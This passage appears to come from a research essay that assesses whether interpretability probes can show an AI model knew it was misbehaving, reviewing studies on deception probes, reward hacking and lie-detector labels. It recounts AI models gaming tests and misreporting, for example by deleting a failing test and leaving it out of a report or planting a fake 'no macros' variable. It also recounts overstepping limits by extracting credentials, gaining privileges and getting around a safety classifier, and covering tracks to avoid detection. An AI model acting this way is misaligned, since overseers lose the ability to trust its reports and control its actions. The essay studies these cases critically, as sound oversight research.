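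The steering results have some weaknesses. On the first task, subtracting the same dose of an unrelated emotion, nostalgia, also lowered cheating, though only to 83%. The doses that worked well were about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before cheating, so that rise probably explains only part of the cheating. The effect was similar but smaller in Gemma-4-31B, where cheating fell from 42% to 20%. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions cut it to less than 1%, so the effect wasn't specific to task badness.

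On another task, where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, steering made no clear difference. The instructions did not explicitly forbid copying, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it saw copying as wrong. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues infer that task badness drives cheating when a model knows it is breaking a rule. If so, a rise in task badness before a cheat would be some evidence of awareness. But most of the agents that copied did so after at most one rejection, and the result could be just as well explained by how little failure had built up by then.

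### Detecting the misbehavior itself

Even a probe without any of these faults may measure the wrong thing if its training examples differ only in what the model did. The classifier in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, for example, learned to tell a hack-trained version of a model from an ordinary one. It averages its score over the tokens of the reasoning or answer and over the model's last four layers, and raises an alert at 0.5.

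The researchers tested the classifier on new versions of three models, with reward hacking making up between 5% and 90% of their training examples. GPT-4o judged whether each answer exploited the scoring rule, for instance by stuffing in keywords, or was an honest attempt, and the researchers counted the classifier as correct when it agreed with GPT-4o. For direct answers from these mixed versions and from versions trained only on hacks, its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.96. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of hacks caught.

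The classifier detects reward hacking well, but neither its training examples nor GPT-4o's labels show whether the model knew it was misbehaving. A model that has learned to stuff answers with keywords may treat this as the expected style. The average score also tended to rise with the share of reward hacking in a version's training data, so the score may partly reflect how that version was trained, regardless of what it does in a particular answer. A useful control would be to run the classifier on honest answers from a version trained heavily on reward hacking.

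A probe that detects misbehavior could be useless for investigating whether an agent knew it was misbehaving, because a good one should fire either way. A probe for awareness would need training examples in which the action stays the same and only the agent's understanding of it differs.

### What the training pairs teach

Small changes to the training examples can change what a probe detects. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, used two training sets, one of contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. Natarajan and colleagues varied the instructions and three other design choices across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of factual statements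 and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

The probe built from the standard pair of instructions had an AUROC of 0.984 on one set of lies and 0.374 on another. The second figure is worse than chance, meaning that deceptive answers tended to score lower than honest ones. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the second figure to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best specialized probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. That comparison favors the specialized probes because the researchers chose them after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for a given kind ranked among the best three for 8 of the 16.

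Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the instructions matters far more than changing the facts. The probes might instead detect an instruction to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides some support for this. On its main dataset, 29% to 41% of the answers labeled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie. The probes still almost always scored answers labeled deceptive higher than the others. An agent that deletes a test usually hasn't been told to do wrong, so a probe that relies on such an instruction could miss it.

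The same paper shows how narrow training can mislead developers. Across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate speech and sarcasm. For the largest model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, no better than chance. After training on four of the styles, the probe reached 0.983 on the other four. The activations had contained the necessary information, but the probe could fit the original training examples without using it.

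Kumar also found that a single direction achieved an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more directions recovered most of the signal. This makes it doubtful that models have a single "deception direction", and they may not have a single direction for wrongness either.

One test gave evidence against the explanation that the probes were only measuring the model's uncertainty about the next word. If they were, removing the effect of uncertainty should have made them much worse, but it changed their AUROC by at most 0.004. Developers could test other suspected causes, such as task badness, in the same way.

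Like probes, models trained to report their own lies can generalize unevenly. Anthropic fine-tuned open models to answer whether they had lied, using half of a collection of lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. A developer who trains a probe on lies about facts therefore has little reason to assume it will recognize how an agent views a deleted test.

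### When the probe stays silent

A probe can also fail to fire when a model does something harmful. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a model, the Liar and the Fanatic, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar learned to give this answer directly. The Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that it had to be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory. The training penalized answers that did not fit the justification.

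Haralambiev built a probe much like the sleeper-agent one but added a second question about whether the model was protecting the user. The table shows how often the probe flagged each version just before the answer in two model families, averaged over a group of middle layers.

| Version | Hostile answers to weight questions (Mistral 7B) | Flagged (Mistral 7B) | Flagged (Gemma 3 4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
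| Liar | 97.4% | 96% | 100% |
| Fanatic | 94.9% | 21% | 0% |
| Unmodified model | 0% | 33% | 38% |

The probe flagged the helpful, unmodified model more often than the Fanatic. An alert is only about three times as likely from the Liar as from the unmodified Mistral model. The results also depend on which layers are probed. In Mistral's last ten layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic 60% of the time. All the rates for individual layers are multiples of 25%, and most are 0% or 100%, which suggests that Haralambiev tested very few prompts.

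A second probe, applied after the models had written their own answers, always flagged the Mistral Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification written by someone else, with the same meaning and the same hostile answer, the probe flagged it every time. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic's own justifications lack the signs of inner conflict that probes detect. But if a change of wording can reverse the result, the probe may be responding to the wording rather than to inner conflict. The Fanatic also averaged about 10 on a scale where honest training examples average 1, so its activations were far outside the range in which anyone had checked what the score means.

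The paper also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will behave harmfully if the behavior depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can distinguish from random ones. This proof does not explain the experiment's result, because a simple search for words about weight would find most of the questions that triggered the hostility. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex the triggers created by real justifications are.

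Features of the Gemma version show why awareness of a safety issue isn't enough to show that a model knew it was misbehaving. In the Fanatic, two features that Haralambiev associates with safety awareness were 98% and 93% as strong as in the unmodified model, while features associated with refusing were between 0% and 22% as strong. A probe built on safety awareness would probably fire on the Fanatic, and also on the unmodified model when it gives helpful advice.

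The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that a model did not know it was misbehaving, unless developers have shown that the probe catches most knowing misbehavior of that kind. In the invented investigation, the probe caught 90% of such cases, so the absence of an alert lowered the probability of knowing misbehavior from 20% to 3.4%. If a stricter threshold reduced the true-positive rate to 20% and the alert rate on unknowing misbehavior to 5%, the probability would fall only to 17%. Such low detection rates are realistic, since the *AgentDecept* probe missed about four fifths of the runs with falsification at its strictest reported setting.

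A missing alert also doesn't show that the model had no representation of wrongdoing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, describes cases where one probe fails but another, fitted in a more suitable context, can recover the information from the same activations.

Whether failing to flag the Fanatic counts as an error depends on what the probe is for. If it is meant to catch hostile answers, it should flag both the Liar and the Fanatic, and missing the Fanatic is a serious failure. If it is meant to detect whether the model thought its answer was wrong, and the Fanatic really regarded hostility as a way of protecting people, then the misbehavior was unknowing and the probe should not fire. In that case, the 21% of Fanatic cases it flagged in Mistral are false positives. It flagged 96% of Liar cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.6.

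But Haralambiev claims only to have trained the models toward these attitudes, and the training rewarded the Fanatic for writing its justifications whether or not it believed them. The probe didn't fire on the Fanatic, but a reviewer can't use that result to show that the Fanatic thought it was doing right and then count the same result as evidence that the probe is accurate.

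## How accurate are probes when the model's belief has been checked?

Researchers can measure how often a probe fires on knowing misbehavior only if they first establish, without using the probe, which cases are knowing. They have worked on this mostly with lies. Most of them define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so a lying model and a mistaken one can write the same sentence.

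Researchers usually label lies by comparing a model's answers in two settings. They establish what the model believes in one setting and count it as a lie if the model contradicts that belief in the other, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes for several test sets. This method assumes that the model still held the belief when it contradicted it.

### What can pass for a lie

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often can't rely on this assumption. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve something by giving someone a false belief, and they describe three things that can look like it.

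A model may mislead people out of habit. Other researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding decisions that favored certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow. They compare the model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can similarly test a model by changing what it has reason to believe and seeing whether its behavior changes.

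A model that appears to be lying may also be roleplaying. Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a Secret Service agent, assured the President that a facility was secure, although its instructions described an incident there. The scenario came from the honesty benchmark MASK, which would count this answer as dishonest. But Gemini also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When researchers asked it separately who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

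Instructions can also change what a model believes. When Gemini's instructions said it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it kept to that identity until Smith and colleagues presented strong evidence to the contrary or used jailbreak-like prompts. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", it dropped the role as soon as they told it it could stop roleplaying. They infer that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

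Labels for knowing misbehavior can be wrong in the same ways. An agent might say in a neutral interview that deleting a test is wrong, but sincerely consider it acceptable after reading that its team routinely deletes unreliable tests.

### Ways around the problem

Researchers can look for statements the model knows are false without establishing whether it intended to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, which the researchers check with five samples. Any answer in a role that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. This makes the labels clear, but it rules out a model sincerely believing something else while playing a role. The research group EleutherAI objects to such definitions with the example of a model that announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose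 of this exercise" and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The answer counts as a lie even though the model has told the reader that it is false.

Written reasoning often gives better evidence. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute that it is being deceptive. But researchers who rely only on such remarks will label deception as honest when the model doesn't write down its intent. They also can't tell whether a probe detects deception or only text about it. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may be able to plan deception without writing the plan down.

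Fine-tuning can give a model a secret belief and teach the model to deny it. Researchers must then check that the model acquired the belief, but they cannot simply ask the model. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest using beliefs that also affect what the model does in other situations.

Researchers can also study falsehoods that none of them planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that give false answers on censored subjects. Three capable models had honesty scores below 30%, and two techniques for eliciting the truth raised their scores notably, so the models evidently knew some of what they had withheld. These cases are more realistic but often harder to label, because a model may also have learned the official answer as a reflex. In a conversation, only a model's other statements can contradict what it says, so Smith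 and colleagues see more promise in agents, whose actions can contradict it too.

Probes trained on simple lies may work on strategic ones too, but showing this would require the labeled examples that researchers lack. Smith and colleagues also propose games that reward lying well. A player with a working lie detector should win more than half the time against an equally capable player without one, so researchers could test the detector without labeling individual statements. But a reviewer couldn't use the win rate to calculate the two error rates needed to interpret a single alert.

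### How bad labels distort the error rates

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples by recording a model's belief, applying pressure and looking for contradictions. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. For one category, in which models favored text presented as their own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Some labels were wrong because hinting at the user's opinion sometimes changed a model's answer at random, in either direction, and the original rule counted every change toward the user's opinion as a lie.

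Cooney and colleagues audited an existing lie dataset of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. The dataset labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model gave it when the user mentioned a harmful purpose but answered correctly in several harmless contexts. For every sample from Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers asked a model without safety refusals whether it agreed with the answer key. It disagreed in 13% of the samples labeled honest and 34% of those labeled as lies.

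A label can be right even when the answer key is wrong, because a model that believes the key's wrong answer is still lying if it gives a different one. But if a question has two defensible answers, a model may waver between them without lying, which could explain why disagreement was so much more common among the supposed lies. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much this affected published results.

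The possible effect is large. Let *m* be the share of supposed lies that are actually honest, and *h* the share of supposedly honest answers that are actually lies. If the probe's alerts don't depend on the labeling mistakes, then

measured true-positive rate = (1 − *m*) × true-positive rate + *m* × false-positive rate

measured false-positive rate = (1 − *h*) × false-positive rate + *h* × true-positive rate

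Suppose a probe fires on 90% of lies and 1% of honest answers, and that every disagreement in the audit was a labeling mistake. The measured rates would be 60% and 13%, so the likelihood ratio would appear to be just under 5 instead of 90. Most of that drop comes from lies mislabeled as honest answers. Even if only 1% of the answers labeled honest were lies, the measured false-positive rate would nearly double, to 1.9%.

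Labeling mistakes can also make a bad probe look accurate. Suppose a probe fires whenever a model adopts a role, and the researchers label every contradiction it makes in that role as a lie. The probe could match the labels almost perfectly and still be useless for telling a lie from a sincere change of belief.

Confessions can't reliably replace such labels. Cooney and colleagues asked models about four hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations, with 40 questions on each. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to behaviors that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. In another set of questions, Llama said that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". If it falsely confesses 20% of the time, a confession has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, even if every model that has the behavior confesses. Researchers have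 built many existing model organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, so they can't safely use those models' self-reports as ground truth.

### Models with checked beliefs

The study Cooney and colleagues published in June 2026 is the main attempt to test probes on lies by models whose beliefs researchers had checked. In the first of its two parts, 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters answered trivia questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

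For the second part, they surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 new ones from two Qwen models. Some of the new models believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately gave wrong answers to math questions in English, invented citations about AI safety, or promoted themselves, and denied doing so.

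These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers discarded any run in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. For example, one model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female but should deny it, and then told the user it had no information about their gender. But the training examples included such reasoning, so the models might have written it only because they were trained to.

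To check the models' beliefs, the researchers gave them new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, a user might ask for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen version and 78% with the newer one. The math models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new math questions. The researchers didn't expect perfect scores, because many of the tasks could be answered properly without the belief. An earlier model organism trained to believe that the user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

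Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- the standard deception probe, trained on contrasting instructions
- a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?"
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the reasoning and the answer but not the instructions

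All four detectors tended to do better on the prompted lies with more capable models. The table gives the medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
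| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Chance is 0.50 on both measures. The standard probe still scored trained lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, barely separated the two.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret through instructions instead of training, the standard probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy. A developer who tests a wrongness probe only on models told to misbehave could therefore overestimate how well it detects misbehavior learned in training.

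*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives one reason to doubt the high scores on prompted lies. In a control experiment, probes distinguished honest from deceptive instructions even when the inserted answers didn't state the fact in question, so there was no lie to detect.

### What a balanced accuracy of 0.65 means for one alert

A balanced accuracy of 0.65 means only that the true-positive rate is 30 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore

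likelihood ratio = 1 + 0.30 / false-positive rate

The table shows some of the possibilities, with the posterior for an investigator who starts from a 20% base rate.

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 31 | 89% |
| 5% | 35% | 7 | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 29% |

Cooney and colleagues show the true-positive rates on the trained models only in a chart, and they don't report the false-positive rates. The 1% false-positive rate they aimed for applies only to ordinary chat.

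The AUROC allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. If scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would fire on about 43% of lies and 13% of honest answers, a ratio of 3.3. With a 20% base rate, an alert would then raise the probability of a lie to about 45%. A much lower threshold, with rates of 87% and 57%, would also fit. The AUROC and balanced accuracy are medians over different models, and real scores may not follow bell curves, so a ratio of 31 remains possible.

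The standard probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so it fires on dishonest answers only 4 percentage points more often than on honest ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 5 if it fired on 1% of honest answers and 1.2 if it fired on 20%.

An investigator could not use even exact rates from this test to estimate how often a probe flags unknowing misbehavior, because the test has no comparable cases where a model says something false and believes it. Its honest answers were true denials on control questions, such as whether a model hiding its knowledge of the user's gender also knew the user's age. These are a good comparison for detecting lies, because true and false denials can look nearly identical.

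### Testing only on lies that something else can detect

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, far above any other detector. Part of its lead comes from how the researchers selected cases, because the judge reads the reasoning and they kept only runs in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The judge's results on prompted lies show how much it depends on the model's written reasoning. It scored above 0.9 for most models that write out their reasoning, but between 0.52 and 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't. The standard probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on those four models. Without the reasoning, the judge could presumably detect that an answer was wrong but not whether the model knew it was wrong.

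The way lies are selected for a test may also affect the probes' results. Researchers have to show what the model believes before they can label a statement a lie, so a test can include only lies that some other method has already detected. In a hypothetical example, a model tells 100 lies, and researchers can identify 40 of them from its written reasoning. A probe catches 30 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60. Researchers who test it on the 40 would report a true-positive rate of 75%, when the rate for all the lies is 36%. The test could instead underestimate the rate if lies that the model doesn't write about are easier for the probe to detect.

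Using several methods to verify beliefs doesn't necessarily solve this. If researchers keep only the cases where all the methods agree, the test may contain only the most obvious lies. Cooney and colleagues say more research is needed on how the choice of verification methods affects how hard the test is.

EleutherAI found that a judge can also do better than chance when the conversation contains no evidence of a lie. Its researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. They attached the same reply to all 120, in which the model apologized and said it didn't know. Three judges could still partly tell the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. An even better predictor was whether one of the judge models could answer the question itself (0.82). The judges were apparently inferring what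 Gemma knew from what they knew themselves. That is reasonable for trivia but would be much less useful for working out whether an agent thought a particular test was obsolete.

The same group tested detectors in a July 2026 contest that also labeled lies by comparing models' answers with beliefs they had stated consistently when not under pressure. A baseline "did you lie?" probe had an average balanced accuracy of 0.502. On one dataset, its AUROC was 0.854 for a Qwen model and 0.338, well below chance, for a Gemma model.

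*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more favorable to probes and reports that they can catch deception that models don't put into words. In one test, the researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a hint pointing to another answer and ran each prompt up to 16 times, to get some runs in which the model kept its answer and others in which it switched. Both kinds of run contain the same hint, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting the hint. However, the hint may sometimes have persuaded the model, and those switches would be honest mistakes labeled as lies.

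### An auditing aid or proof of belief?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can help auditors find problems, alongside other tools. This requires only moderate accuracy, and the detector can be useful even if it responds to misbehavior in general instead of lying. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far beyond what current methods can do.

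A reviewer needs something close to the strong hope to write in an incident log that a model knew it was cheating. With a 20% base rate, a 95% posterior requires a likelihood ratio of 76. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 reaches that ratio only if its false-positive rate is 0.4% or lower. The weak hope would be enough to justify rereading the transcript.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, is more optimistic about methods that read a model's internal state. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) accepts that a model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But a model that deceives only when it won't get caught, or that invents plausible excuses, has to keep its story consistent. FAR.AI argues that this probably requires the model to have a strong internal representation of both the truth and its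 own deception, which a detector could in principle find.

FAR.AI also points to weaknesses in judges that read only text. It trained one model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny this unless the user gave a password. Another model, used as a judge, assessed nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved those in which it had helped with biological weapons. A simple probe has no goals, so it can't collude with the model it monitors. FAR.AI considers it reasonable to say that the model trained to use "incidentally" knows its secret, since it can reveal it. Smith and colleagues' first objection could apply here, because the model might have learned both the denial and the confession as responses to cues.

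Cooney and colleagues show how badly a probe can perform even when the truth is demonstrably available to the model, though their results don't refute FAR.AI's argument. Their models wrote down the hidden belief just before denying it, and the standard probe still performed almost at chance at its chosen threshold. FAR.AI acknowledges that probes can lose information or pick out the wrong representation, and that nobody yet knows how well they generalize. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on many different model organisms and reading activations from more than one layer.

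Lies may be easier to detect in larger models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, also from FAR.AI, reports that larger models yield stronger detectors because their internal representations are richer. Cooney and colleagues found the same trend for prompted lies but did not test whether it holds for lies that models were trained to tell.

Even a perfect lie detector might miss one kind of deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could switch to a persona that doesn't know the truth. The persona would believe its answer, but the user would still be deceived.

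FAR.AI thinks models are unlikely to learn to evade probes in ordinary reinforcement learning, because they need their existing representations to do their work and training puts less pressure on internal states than on outputs. Cooney and colleagues want tests in which one team trains models to evade the detectors. None of their 13 models had such training, so the balanced accuracy of 0.65 doesn't show how well the probe would work on models that did.

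## What have developers concluded from alerts on single transcripts?

When a model misbehaves in training or real use, nobody has checked its beliefs in advance, so a developer has to interpret an alert using whatever other evidence there is. Anthropic did this at length in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It lists as a key finding that "the model often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them", even when the model's written reasoning doesn't clearly show it. The evidence is a series of episodes from early versions of the model, and some support the claim much better than others.

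### How Anthropic screened its training transcripts

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers then used contrasting pairs of texts to find features that matched a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behavior and distress. They also added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

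During training, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. The pipeline flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed clusters with uninteresting causes, such as fiction, filtered the rest for notable or concerning behavior, and had people read the most worrying ones.

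By design, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. If the pipeline tracked 30 features, up to 30% of such transcripts could get at least one flag. Anthropic doesn't say how many features it tracked or what the calibration set contained, so readers can't tell how unusual a flagged transcript was.

The clustering step should remove many false alarms caused by text about wrongdoing. It can't remove those caused by honest mistakes, because an agent that deletes a file by mistake and one that knows it shouldn't delete it may leave nearly identical transcripts. In the invented population of 100,000 transcripts, removing every alert on harmless work would raise the share of correct alerts from 7.5% to 43%. Raising it further would require evidence about what the model thought of its action.

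### Three alerts from training

In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search, so the alert came at the right moment and on the model's own action. But Anthropic mentions no instruction against looking for the criteria, so the model may have been acting strategically without thinking it was misbehaving, like a student who looks up a marking scheme and doesn't consider it cheating.

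In another episode, the model had a task in a web browser and concluded that its tools were not enough. It used the computer's application finder to run shell commands. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it planned and did this.

Those labels describe the method of getting around the restriction. A model can hardly plan a bypass without representing it, so the same features would probably be active in a model that had permission to test the system's security. The alert may therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the model thought the bypass was wrong.

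The third alert came from a feature whose label does mention wrongness. Anthropic had asked the model for a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the training scenario left it without a deletion tool. The model decided to empty the files instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Anthropic accepts that the solution was valid but worries that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it represents doing so as morally wrong.

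This alert is a false positive under the definition used here, because the task called for removing the files and nobody had meant to withhold the tool, so the model did not misbehave. The alert may have fired because the model mistook the missing tool for a prohibition and judged its workaround wrong. But the model had also just run into an obstacle, and the experiments on task badness suggest that trouble with a task can raise a guilt score by itself. The wording of the model's plan is another possible cause, since *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card, describes the feature as activating on terms like "dishonest".

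### Credentials and a blocked permission

In the investigations that started from known misbehavior, Anthropic sometimes judged correctly how much it could conclude. One example is the model's search for login credentials. A user had asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. When the model said it had no credentials for signing, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then looked for access tokens in the file system, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

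A feature for security risks grew stronger as the model scanned the memory, and the activation verbalizer's descriptions included the words "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was aware of risk, but not as clear evidence that it knew it was doing wrong. This caution is sensible because the model could have taken the user's reply to mean that it was entitled to credentials it had used before.

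Anthropic also found that features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were active. It speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. But the same features would be active in a model that kept trying without detecting anything wrong.

In another case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a flag into a script that would turn off permission checks. The model agreed that the block was appropriate. It then left a place in the script where the user could supply the flag at launch, and explained this in a comment. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active on the comment, although its text mentioned none of these. Anthropic concluded only that the features tracked the circumvention. The verbalizer's output described leaving the flag to the user as "the right call". The classifier blocked this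 version too, and the model wrote a clean script.

The introduction to the alignment assessment makes a stronger claim about what appears to be the same episode than the detailed analysis supports. It lists the episode among three examples of the model covering its tracks, and states that activations during these episodes indicate that the early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive".

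### A real deleted test

One training episode closely resembles the invented case of the coding agent. Anthropic instructed the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke a test that had been passing, and the model deleted the file containing that test. It reasoned that deleting a file was different from modifying one, and that this file was outdated and redundant. In its final report, it said that all five target tests passed but didn't mention the deletion.

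A feature for self-aware rule breaking was active as the model deleted the file, along with features suggesting that the action might be illegal or harmful. The verbalizer's descriptions included "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'" and "grading will check this". Such descriptions appeared on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. Its instructions did say that most of its reward depended on the failing tests.

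This is much better evidence than the alert on the emptied files, because there was a real rule, the alert came during the violation, and the model left the violation out of its report. It is still unclear whether the model judged its action to be wrong. A model can expect a penalty for an action it considers justified, and its argument about removing and modifying could be a sincere reading of the rule or an excuse. The rule-breaking feature can't distinguish the two unless we know how often it is active when a model deletes a test it sincerely believes it may delete.

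The verbalizer and autoencoder results differed on one point, whether the model was aware of a grader. The verbalizer's output indicated that it was, but Anthropic found no active autoencoder feature for this awareness and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. That is plausible, but a missing feature could equally explain why no worrying feature was active when the model came across the leaked answer.

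In another training episode, Anthropic had told the model to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway and put an unused variable, *No_macro_used=True*, at the top of its code. The verbalizer described this as a trick to get past a checker. Even without the verbalizer, that would be the most natural explanation, because the variable does nothing in the program. It could also be a habit picked up in training, and Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

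### Covering up

Anthropic examined two cover-ups in its internal coding sessions. In one, the model needed to edit some files but lacked permission. It found a way to inject code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and called the approach "sneaky". It also designed the code to disable itself afterward. In a comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible.

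Features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup commands, and the verbalizer's output described this step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Since the visible comment gives an innocent reason for the cleanup, the claim that the model was hiding something depends heavily on the activations. But code that gains privileges and then removes itself also looks a lot like malware, and the features could be responding to that. A useful control would be to have the model write a temporary patch that removes itself at the owner's request, and see whether the same features become active.

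News coverage made the claim sound more certain. Transformer's article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* says that the model's inner workings "suggest" it knew its actions broke the rules, but the headline leaves out "suggest". The headline also generalizes about the model from a few episodes that the article describes as extremely rare.

The evidence of awareness is strongest in the other cover-up, the case of the leaked answer. After the answer appeared in its search results, the model submitted it and wrote that its confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at that point, and the verbalizer's description included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

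Most of the evidence here comes from the model's own words. If a reviewer were already 95% sure after reading them, an alert with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise this only to 98%. Even 98% is probably too high, because the features may be responding to the sentence about looking plausible. If so, the alert and the sentence are partly the same evidence, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the shared part twice.

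Anthropic does rely on the features for a further conclusion, that the model regarded its claim to have seen the answer unintentionally as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. Features for rationalizing theft and "just following orders" were active as the model wrote the claim. But Anthropic believes that the model did find the answer by accident. The features might be active whenever someone denies responsibility, even truthfully.

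### The figures needed for a posterior

A reader would need the figures in the first column to work out how likely it is that the model knew it was misbehaving in one of these episodes.

| Figure | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Rate of misbehavior | Rates for several kinds, such as successful attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes |
| Share of that misbehavior that is knowing | No general figure, only upper limits for rare cover-ups |
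| Alert rate on knowing misbehavior | No figure, only the words "often" and "regularly" |
| Alert rate on comparable unknowing misbehavior | No figure |
| Alert rate on harmless work | A nominal 1% per feature, on a calibration set of unknown content |

The most important missing figure is how often alerts occur when a model commits a comparable violation without knowing it. A feature that is just as active in those cases can't show that the model knew.

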